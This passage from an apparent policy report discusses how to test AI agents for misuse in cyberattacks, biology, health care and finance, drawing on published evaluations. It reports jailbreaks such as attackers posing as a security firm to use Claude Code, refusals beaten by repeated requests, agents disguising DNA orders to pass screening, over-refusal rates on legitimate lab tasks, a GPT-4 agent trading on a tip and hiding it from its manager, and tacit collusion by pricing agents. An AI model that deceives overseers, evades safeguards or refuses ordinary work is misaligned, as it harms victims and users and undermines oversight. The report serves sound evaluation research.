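UK AISI also tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than about 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then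 well above even this faster trend, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or grown by a factor of a little over 4 a year, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates use different tasks and reliability levels, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to one set of tasks.

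These estimates are less certain than they look. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can no longer show at what task length the model's reliability would begin to fall. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that a time horizon is impossible to calculate. The estimates therefore understate what a misuser with a larger token budget could do. They also come from self-contained tasks, which leave out networks and defenders.

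Under a duty to test, a doubling time is useful for setting how often tests must be repeated. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold between yearly tests. Updates to an existing model can also justify a retest. In UK AISI's tests, a later version of the same Mythos Preview model made twice as many complete runs of The Last Ones as the earlier version and was the first to finish Cooling Tower.

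### What attackers have done with agents so far

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each operation. The attackers told the agent that it worked for a security firm and split the job into tasks that each looked harmless. The agent also made things up, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.

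This agent was less capable than those tested on the ranges, as its model was older than any in the table above, but the arrangement was more dangerous because skilled people could take over when it failed. UK AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. For misuse, that may matter more than what an agent can do alone, because a state's hacking team has no reason to make it work unaided. A mandatory list should include tests of the agent alone and of people of stated skill working with and without it.

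Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts found that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for malware-related preparation. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught on its own service, so it leaves out careful attackers and users of other models. Preparation may also be overrepresented, because a developer can see it more easily than the attack itself, which may run elsewhere. Still, the finding suggests that most of these users wanted help before an attack rather than an agent to carry it out, and that testers should not let end-to-end demonstrations displace tests of how much an agent speeds up the early stages.

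Attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses. According to the NCSC's annual report, as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes, such as deceptive e-mails and misused accounts. A very cheap agent that is merely competent at using these routes could do more harm than one that discovers a new flaw. At $168 for a median run of the kind that solved Zero Energy, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

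In the spring, the sceptics' best argument was cost. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated from the April results that a human expert would complete The Last Ones more cheaply, faster and more reliably. That may well have been true of a model that finished three runs in ten. By December, a model was finishing every run on a harder network, at a cost equal to what a specialist might charge for an hour or two.

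### Why refusals are a poor measure

In a 2026 study of eight models, six almost never refused tasks that involved attacking websites. That doesn't necessarily make them bad models, because security professionals use the same commands as thieves when they attack websites with the owners' permission, and the task itself doesn't show whether permission exists. A model that refused every such request would be useless to the people who repair websites, but one that accepted a plausible story about a security firm would also have helped the spies of 2025.

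Refusals are also easy to get past by repeating the request. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. If a model has an independent 90% chance of refusing each request, it has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten requests.

A better safeguard test for this kind of work would give the model each job twice, once with good evidence of the owner's permission and once without, and count how often it refuses authorized work or helps with unauthorized work. It would also measure how much of an attack an account can complete before the developer's monitoring stops it. A developer that verifies its security customers and monitors their activity could score well even if it allowed nearly every request. Relying on refusals alone would lead to a bad score if users lied about having permission.

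### When the target is a plant

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Attacks on them can injure people nearby and damage equipment, which, unlike office files, cannot be restored from a backup. These attacks therefore rank much higher on the list by the criteria of severity and reversibility.

An attack on a waterworks also has an extra stage. An intruder who controls the computers still has to get past safety devices and human operators, and has to know which change would do damage. Few criminals have that knowledge, which has helped protect such plants so far. An agent that could supply it would remove that obstacle, so turning control of the computers into a physical effect needs its own entry in the list of capabilities to test, and a simulated office network can't test for it.

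Defence is also slower, because energy companies still run many old systems that were never meant to be on the internet, and operators often can't repair them quickly or add modern security. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026).

There is little public evidence from simulated industrial plants. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part, so the attempt didn't test its skill with the equipment. By May, a later version had completed three of ten runs. These runs show that a model can get through both parts of a small, undefended simulation. They don't show what it could do to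 a plant with different equipment, or how operators would respond.

Given the April result, testers should use two starting points, one in the office network and one already inside the control system. Otherwise, a strong barrier to the control system would keep the test from measuring what the agent could do inside it, where a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password would start.

Better simulators exist. The *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range*, a US platform for studying the security of energy systems, combines grid-scale hardware with simulation so researchers can experiment without touching a live system. AI developers are unlikely to own anything comparable. A duty to test against realistic industrial systems would have to come with access to shared facilities, or companies would meet it with oversimplified models.

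Power, water and transport need different tests because they fail in different ways. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and a disturbance in one place can spread before anyone can react. Testers need to know whether an agent could attack several sites at once, since a grid that survives the loss of one site might not survive the loss of five. Simultaneous attacks on offices mainly add more victims, but on a grid they could also bring down the whole system.

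Water moves slowly, and full tanks give operators some hours to respond to an attack. The score in a waterworks test should therefore depend on whether staff would notice a change to the water before it reached people's taps, so the test needs real operators or good stand-ins. Many waterworks are small and have nobody on duty whose main job is security, so a test against a well-defended one would understate the risk to the rest.

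Railway signals generally stop the trains when something goes wrong, so an agent might halt a network fairly easily and still be far from able to cause a collision. Tests need to score the two separately, because a result that counts either one as "success" would be useless for setting a threshold. Self-driving vehicles have no such simple safe state at speed, and the agent may be part of the vehicle.

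Operators are starting to deploy their own agents, and someone might misuse one of these instead of bringing their own. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems, vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds that none of these fields has a standardised way to evaluate whether an agent can be trusted, and warns that an agent's actions may have irreversible effects. The paper is concerned with reliability more than misuse, but the lack of standardised evaluation is a problem for both.

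Joint guidance on agentic AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and limit what an agent can reach. An operator can test those limits by listing every setting in the plant that the agent can change, then having someone with an ordinary employee's access try to make the agent exceed them. The test is short if the agent can only read measurements, but if it can open valves, the operator needs to know that equipment outside the agent's control will block a dangerous command, whoever gave it.

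In its advice after Zero Energy, which concerns attacks from outside, the NCSC asks organisations to cut needless internet exposure, repair flaws within hours, monitor continuously, and take offline whatever they can't scan, repair or monitor. Help Net Security notes that this largely mirrors what the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others recommend against agentic attacks. The last step is hard for a utility, because the old controller that nobody can monitor may run the pumps.

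### Defenders want the same agents

Every capability discussed so far, except perhaps destroying things, also helps people protect networks. The systems in DARPA's contest repaired flaws for about $152 each. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. A rule keeping such models from everyone would mainly hurt the people who obey it.

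This is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weak one against testing, because only a test can show when a model has become strong enough that defenders should get it before the public does. OpenAI followed roughly that course in *Path to Astra*, assessing the model against its own "Critical" threshold before release. Testing does cause delay and expense, which would fall hardest on small firms that build defensive tools on another developer's model. Those firms could reasonably rely on the developer's results unless they add a dangerous tool or train the model further.

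Restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start of a few months before open-weight models catch up. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Defenders can use the head start well only if somebody measures the closed model's capability promptly and tells them.

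A few months' warning may be enough for a software company, which can search its own code with the new model, fix what it finds, and send the fix to customers overnight. A waterworks that must wait for a planned shutdown to replace a controller gains far less from the same warning. The same model can therefore favour defenders in one sector and attackers in another, so a single finding that it "helps defenders more than attackers" would not justify excusing it from tests on simulated plant equipment.

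## Which capabilities matter in biology, chemistry and health care?

An attack on a computer network can take place entirely on computers. Making a biological or chemical weapon can't, because somebody has to obtain materials and do laboratory work that often fails. A chatbot can advise on that work, but an agent can take over parts of it. Six capabilities are candidates for testing:

- combining published research into a plan that suits the user's skills and equipment;
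- working out why an experiment failed;
- running specialist design software, such as programs that propose new proteins;
- ordering materials and services, including getting past suppliers' checks;
- writing instructions that laboratory robots can carry out;
- repeating the cycle of experiment, result and revision with little human help.

Written questions can measure only the first two well. To test an agent's use of design software, testers need to give it good programs to run, since NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still beat large general biological models on specific tasks. In one case CSIS describes, researchers used specialised models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. They also needed a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of screening, so a tester would want to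 know how much of the experts' work an agent could do.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three computer tasks: designing DNA fragments to order, disguising an order so that suppliers' checks would miss it, and programming a laboratory robot that handles liquids. It reports that every agent beat the median human expert on all three, although three models refused the disguise task every time, so their ability at it is unknown. The experts had at most five hours per task and scored between 20% and 33% on average. Some of their mistakes were in programming, so the gap partly reflects how few biologists write good robot software. The agents were weakest at disguising orders, for which no published method exists.

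Liu and colleagues also had an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, program a real robot to join pieces of DNA in a routine, harmless procedure. The model succeeded in all three attempts. A person loaded the programs and passed error messages back to it.

### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups; 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous requests.

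The trial's main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Less demanding measures favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. In a post hoc analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or considerably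 more than doubling it.

The same statistical model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, again with a wide interval. That is far less than the near tripling you would get by cubing the 1.42. One likely reason is that the tasks, like the steps of the invoice fraud, are not independent.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 people with strong records in forecasting. Respondents predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, and so was the gap between them.

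The trial is good evidence that laboratory work was a serious obstacle for novices using mid-2025 chatbots, but weak evidence about agents of late 2026. The participants used AI mainly as an adviser, and 40% of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. They also had a stocked laboratory, which a real misuser would have to set up, so the trial could overstate what a novice would achieve elsewhere. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding tools that automate laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

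### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Yet access to o3 and the other models made no clear difference to whether participants finished the laboratory work.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions, so the questions contain the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details to mention or whether the answer makes sense. Even in written tests, scores depend on how much of this help the question provides. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology tasks, requires open answers and often makes the model find information for itself. Models' accuracy on it was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier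 version.

Novices do gain a lot when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the accuracy of novices with models at 4.16 times that of the internet group. In another study that CSIS cites, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. That would raise a 10% chance of success to about 34%. Someone would still have to carry out the procedure.

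Physical tests aren't always harder, however. Liu and colleagues' robot programs worked more often in the real laboratory than in simulation. In simulation, the model sometimes submitted its program without checking it properly, while in the laboratory, the human assistant returned every error message until the program ran. Living cells don't produce error messages, so an agent is likely to take over laboratory work first where the equipment reports exactly what went wrong. Tests with automated equipment should therefore take priority over more quizzes.

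UK AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone and treats the results as indications of what expert testing and human trials would find. Automated tests used to be more useful for ruling out danger, because a model that did worse than experts on every question probably wasn't much help. Now that models beat the experts, a high score doesn't show how much they would help a person in a laboratory.

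Laboratory trials take too long to answer that question before every release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A METR author proposes running about two trials a year, each covering several models, to check whether the cheaper tests still predict anything. A law could likewise require developers to help fund a shared trial and to run the cheaper tests on every model. The author's proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

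### Known weapons and novel ones

An AI's ability to help novices make known weapons needs a different test from its ability to help expert teams develop new ones. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for each. A model has CB-1 (chemical and biological) capability if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capability if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.

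Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether its models cross CB-1, so it treats its recent models as though they do and applies the matching safeguards. A law could let every developer choose between proving that a model falls below a threshold and accepting the safeguards that apply above it. That would save the cost of some trials, but the safeguards would still need testing, and the public would learn less about how great the danger is.

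Whether a model crosses CB-2 is harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

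The exercise can't show that the model closed a gap between generalists and specialists, because every team had the model and nobody measured the gap without it. There were also only six teams. Anthropic ran the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September. The specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart.

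Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. The model rarely produced new ideas, got quantities wrong by as much as a factor of ten, and presented guesses as established figures. Expert users tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward, which may also help explain why novices gained so little in the laboratory trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reached the same conclusion on both thresholds.

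There is less evidence on chemistry. Anthropic's automated tests in this area all concern biology, so its chemical findings depend on small groups of experts. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. In an earlier trial, seven chemists using Mythos 5 did significantly better than three with only the internet, but their plans had problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve. An automated chemistry test that requires an agent to use tools would be a useful addition to any list of mandatory tests.

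The CB-2 threshold also leaves out a danger that Anthropic itself describes. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise its chance of success, even though the model can't replace most kinds of world-class expert (in a few areas, Anthropic says it may now be able to). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases in which the company banned working scientists for activity that could support such weapons, though it could not say that they intended harm. A duty to test should require developers to report how much a model helps experts as well as whether it can replace one.

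### Would screening orders make some model tests unnecessary?

Gene-synthesis firms make DNA to order and can screen both the customer and the requested sequence. If screening reliably stopped novices from getting the material, better advice from AI agents about the later steps would add little danger, and legislators could simplify the tests of that advice.

This would work only if every firm screened well, since a misuser needs just one that doesn't. The United States issued a screening framework in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished when CSIS wrote about it a year later. Screening also doesn't stop people who already have the materials, or people making chemical weapons, which don't require ordering DNA.

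Agents could also weaken the screening itself. The disguised-order test shows whether screening still works, so it matters more where a government relies on screening. Anthropic plans to drop its version of the test from future system cards, but gene-synthesis firms still need the result. They should have a trusted tester use current agents to design harmless trial orders, count how many pass screening, and repeat the exercise when a much stronger model appears. The tester should also check whether an agent can pose as a legitimate research customer.

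Remote laboratories use their own equipment to run experiments for customers. A misuser could have them do the manual work that defeated most of the trial's novices, so they have particular reason to test their defences. They should test whether their staff would recognise a dangerous project split into many ordinary-looking jobs, including jobs from different accounts. They should also check that a customer's agent can't operate equipment beyond what the job requires.

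A laboratory that deploys an agent for its own staff has to decide how readily the agent should refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. The 16 combinations of model and scaffold refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones, because the developers' filters reacted to alarming words and missed dangers in the attached data. Agents that refused more hazardous tasks generally refused more legitimate ones too.

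Wintermute and colleagues reasonably argue that a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. A laboratory can use its own agent for both kinds of task and choose a setting its scientists can work with, as long as a person approves hazardous orders and the agent can't bypass that approval.

### Hospitals and insurers

None of the tests above involves a patient's record, a prescription or a medical bill. The tests on simulated networks in the previous section measure whether an agent can break in and steal a database. A more informative test for health care would give the agent an employee's ordinary access, since many staff need to open records as part of their work. Testers could create records for invented patients in a mock hospital and measure how many the agent copies before anyone notices.

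The ability to alter patient records should be scored separately. Changing a recorded allergy or dose can injure a patient, and a hospital that discovers one false entry may no longer know which others to trust. The test should therefore measure both whether the agent can change a record and whether the hospital can find and reverse every change.

For prescription fraud, testers could use Wintermute and colleagues' paired design. A hospital's agent would receive genuine requests for controlled medicines alongside requests supported by a forged history, and the testers would count how many genuine requests it refused and how many forged ones it accepted. An agent that refused everything suspicious would do badly, because it would leave patients in pain. If the agent can only draft a prescription for a doctor to sign, the test has to include the doctor, because a doctor who signs many drafts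 a day may stop reading them.

As with invoice fraud, the danger of false billing comes from volume, since a dishonest clinic could submit far more invented claims with an agent than with a clerk. The sudden increase ought to trigger an alarm, so the insurer should test its whole system, including the alarm, with batches of invented claims and measure how much money is paid out before somebody stops the payments. If the insurer uses its own agent to approve claims, the test should also give the clinic's agent repeated attempts, because it may learn from each rejection what the insurer's agent will accept.

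## Which capabilities matter in finance?

Most frauds pay only if the money reaches an account the criminal can use. Criminals may therefore bring their own agents to a bank, and they may also try to misuse the bank's own. Leaving aside scams that trick people into paying, which depend on persuasion, six capabilities are candidates for testing.

| Capability | Who could misuse it | How the harm arises |
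|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts under false identities | Fraudsters and launderers | Volume |
| Taking over customers' accounts | Thieves with stolen passwords, dishonest staff | Volume |
| Splitting and routing payments to hide their origin | Launderers, sanctions evaders | Volume, and occasionally one very large theft |
| Manipulating prices through orders or false news | Traders, hostile states | Volume for orders, one large event for false news |
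| Trading on inside information | Employees and advisers with access to secrets | One profitable event at a time |
| Tacit collusion, in which sellers or traders avoid competing without ever agreeing to | Firms that set prices or trade through agents | Many agents acting alike |

### Accounts and laundering

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to a summary by the law firm TLT, the review predicts that AI will make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive by 2030, with tools such as cloned voices and synthetic identities. A useful capability test would therefore measure how many false accounts an agent can open in a day, and at what cost, because getting one forged passport past one bank proves little.

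Most published tests examine the firm's agent instead. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 simulated financial workplaces, each with a database the agent can change and rules it must obey. The workplaces contain 107 planted weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, and the test attacks each one in eight ways, such as posing as someone in authority. It judges an attack's success by what changed in the database, because an agent's written answer doesn't show whether it made a forbidden transfer. It also includes 107 ordinary requests to detect false alarms.

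Across ten models, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. The range was 6.2% to 41.1% on payment tasks and 11.5% to 52.1% on tasks meant to prevent money laundering. Even for Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of the eight attacks worked on 26% of the weaknesses. If the attacks had succeeded independently, the figure would have been about 43%, so the successes cluster on particular weaknesses, which a bank could look for and repair. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score quite differently.

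Tests that use a fixed set of written prompts cost less but provide less evidence. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) has 989 prompts, of which 29 concern money laundering and 28 account takeover. If a model refused all 29 money laundering prompts, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it would comply with fewer than about one in ten similar requests. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) uses a simulated launderer who presses the model over several turns, which is closer to how a real launderer would behave.

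Nobody seems to have published a test of how well an agent launders money, but researchers have built tools that could form part of one. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents trace laundered funds through 24 real cases and 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. *AMLNet* (2025) generates artificial bank transactions with laundering patterns hidden among them. A tester could combine the two approaches by having one agent hide simulated money among artificial transactions while another tries to trace it. The score would be the share of the money that the first agent launders before anyone freezes it. Results from Ethereum would overstate how well agents can trace money through banks, however, because anyone can read Ethereum's whole ledger, while a bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts.

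### Manipulating prices

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see false demand and move the price. An agent can learn to do this without being told to manipulate the market. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, learned to spoof as long as it could place and cancel orders. A dishonest trader could therefore ask an agent for profit, avoid looking at how it trades, and later deny any intent to manipulate the market.

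*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model received market data every minute for twelve minutes and returned its orders. It had to either buy a fixed quantity cheaply or act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time. Neither model set off an alert while buying. As a market maker with no controls on its orders, Sonnet traded with itself, which can create a false impression of market activity, in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced that to 2 of 30.

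Checks that rejected such orders before they reached the market eliminated the alerts, but also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trade by about 15%. Nandi and colleagues point out that zero alerts don't establish that an agent complies with the rules. Here the alerts fell to zero because the checks blocked exactly what the detector flags.

These tests measured what the models tend to do. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design order patterns that would escape detection, it refused in all 240 rounds. They did not reword the request, so the test did not show how well Sonnet could do the task. Two ordinary search programs without a language model then found patterns that the detection rules missed. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 of the sessions produced by these searches that it was given, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

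A language-model agent may therefore add little to the programs a professional trading firm already has. It could add more for an amateur who can't write such a program, and Nandi and colleagues note that brokers now let agents place and cancel orders for customers. The test of uplift should compare amateurs with and without an agent. It should also use several models of how prices respond to orders, because the measured gains from manipulation depended heavily on which model was used.

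False news works differently, since one convincing report that a bank is failing could start a run on it. The damage would depend on how many trading agents react in the same way. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders if their errors are independent, and that agents running the same model may share their errors. Averaging 100 agents' estimates typically cuts the error to a tenth of a single agent's if their errors are independent, but only to about 71% of it if any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

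How much this matters in practice is unknown. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no study of how far one compromised agent moves a market in which other language-model agents trade. It recommends an experiment that puts different agents into one simulated market and controls the fraction that are compromised. Testers could use the same set-up to measure the effect of a false report if they also varied how many agents share a model.

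### Trading on inside information

The best-known experiment on insider trading by AI agents is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put GPT-4 in a simulated trading job, pressured it to make money and gave it a tip about a secret merger. The model often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager. *When Agents Collude* (2026) still uses a version of the scenario and counts the runs in which the agent buys the shares.

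Some tests measure whether an agent will break the law unasked. A test for misuse should measure whether it can help a banker who has already decided to trade on inside information. He can easily buy shares, but he needs the information first. The test should therefore give an agent an ordinary employee's access to calendars, travel bookings and shared files and see whether it can work out which companies are about to merge. It should also check whether the barriers between a bank's advisers and its traders hold when both use the same agent, since an agent with a common memory could carry information across without anyone asking it to.

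### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose two shops each earn £10 a day at a high price and £6 at the competitive price. A shop that undercuts the other earns £15 that day, but the other then cuts its price for good, and both earn £6 a day from then on. If a shop values each day's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous day's, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − *d*) and undercutting is worth 15 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the price high is the better choice if *d* is at least 5/9. So a seller that cares only about today will undercut, but two patient sellers can keep prices high without communicating.

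*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent repeatedly set a price and saw its own sales and profit. The prompt fixed how far ahead each agent should look, and some agents saw less of their rivals' past prices than others. The Q-learning agents in the table below are simpler programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error.

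| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on rivals, one with little | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion mostly weakened when the sellers differed or became more numerous, though three agents colluded more successfully than two. A difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. A test in which an agent meets only copies of itself would therefore exaggerate the danger in a market with varied sellers, but would be roughly accurate for a market in which every seller uses the same agent.

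A high price doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next moves with those in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that punishes undercutting will lower its price too, and the first agent will end up worse off.

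Of the nine prompted language models tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished in this way. Others reached high prices through crude rules. Some, for example, changed how competitively they priced when the experimenters merely multiplied the currency unit by ten. Small models that Tran and Yu trained against different rivals earned the same high profits with or without the ability to punish, so profits did not show which models could punish.

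Keppo and colleagues argue that raised prices harm customers whatever goes on inside the agents, and that measuring outcomes is the only feasible diagnosis. Tran and Yu have shown that a tester can also measure how the agents respond to a forced price cut. Regulators should use prices to decide whether to act, and the response to the cut can help them decide how. For example, making sellers use different agents might break up a cartel that depends on punishment, but it would do little about an agent that misreads its market.

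Most of the evidence on collusion in financial markets comes from programs simpler than AI agents. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who held private information and learned by trial and error. The traders sustained collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. In some conditions they did so through the threat of punishment. In others, random price movements made aggressive orders look worse than they were, so all the traders learned to trade cautiously. In Tran and Yu's one test of GPT-5.5 in a trading market, its results were close to the competitive level.

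Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and that wrongdoing requires intent. He has a point about the word "collusion", and competition law, which is aimed at agreements between people, may not cover agents that coordinate without one. But a firm can also seek collusive results deliberately. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that refining agents' prompts for profit made their collusion more stable, and that this carried over to new settings. A manager could therefore bring about collusion by keeping whichever prompt earns most, without ever writing the word "collude". That is close enough to misuse to justify a test, at least for agents that set prices in markets with few sellers.

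### What practitioners trust

On 17 April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, held a workshop with the FCA on testing AI in finance. More than 30 people attended from Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Morgan Stanley, the Bank of England and other organisations. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that participants in an anonymous poll considered stress tests and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail, more informative than benchmarks or sandbox results. The poll did not include live testing as an option.

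Judging by their other answers, this may be because participants thought that benchmarks miss rare, severe failures and the ways real people interact with AI, and that the most underestimated failures appear only in live, connected systems. In a separate session, some described the tester's job as trying to break the model. A fixed benchmark does this poorly because its questions don't change in response to the system's answers.

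Participants said current methods could not test well enough whether monitoring can detect a harmful failure in time, or how a system behaves in a live or changing environment. These were among the questions they found hardest to answer credibly. They expected banks, regulators and academics to disagree most about how much evidence is enough. Heads of model risk on the panel warned that staff may bypass slow tests, which is a good argument for building tests that a bank can rerun in hours.

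The poll records a small group's opinions and doesn't prove that adversarial testing predicts harm better. Most of the discussion was about agents failing at legitimate tasks. But the preference for adversarial testing applies even more strongly to misuse, because a criminal will look for cases the benchmark left out.

### What supervisors require and what they advise

British regulators have so far relied on existing law. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October 2026 that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In a joint statement that month, the FCA and three other regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.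 Firms' reports could give testers a record of attempted misuse to learn from.

Much of the rest is advice. In November the FCA published guidance on agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms must identify which of these activities need authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Existing law already requires this, and the guidance explains that law. The FCA says its September web page on AI and cyber resilience adds no rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

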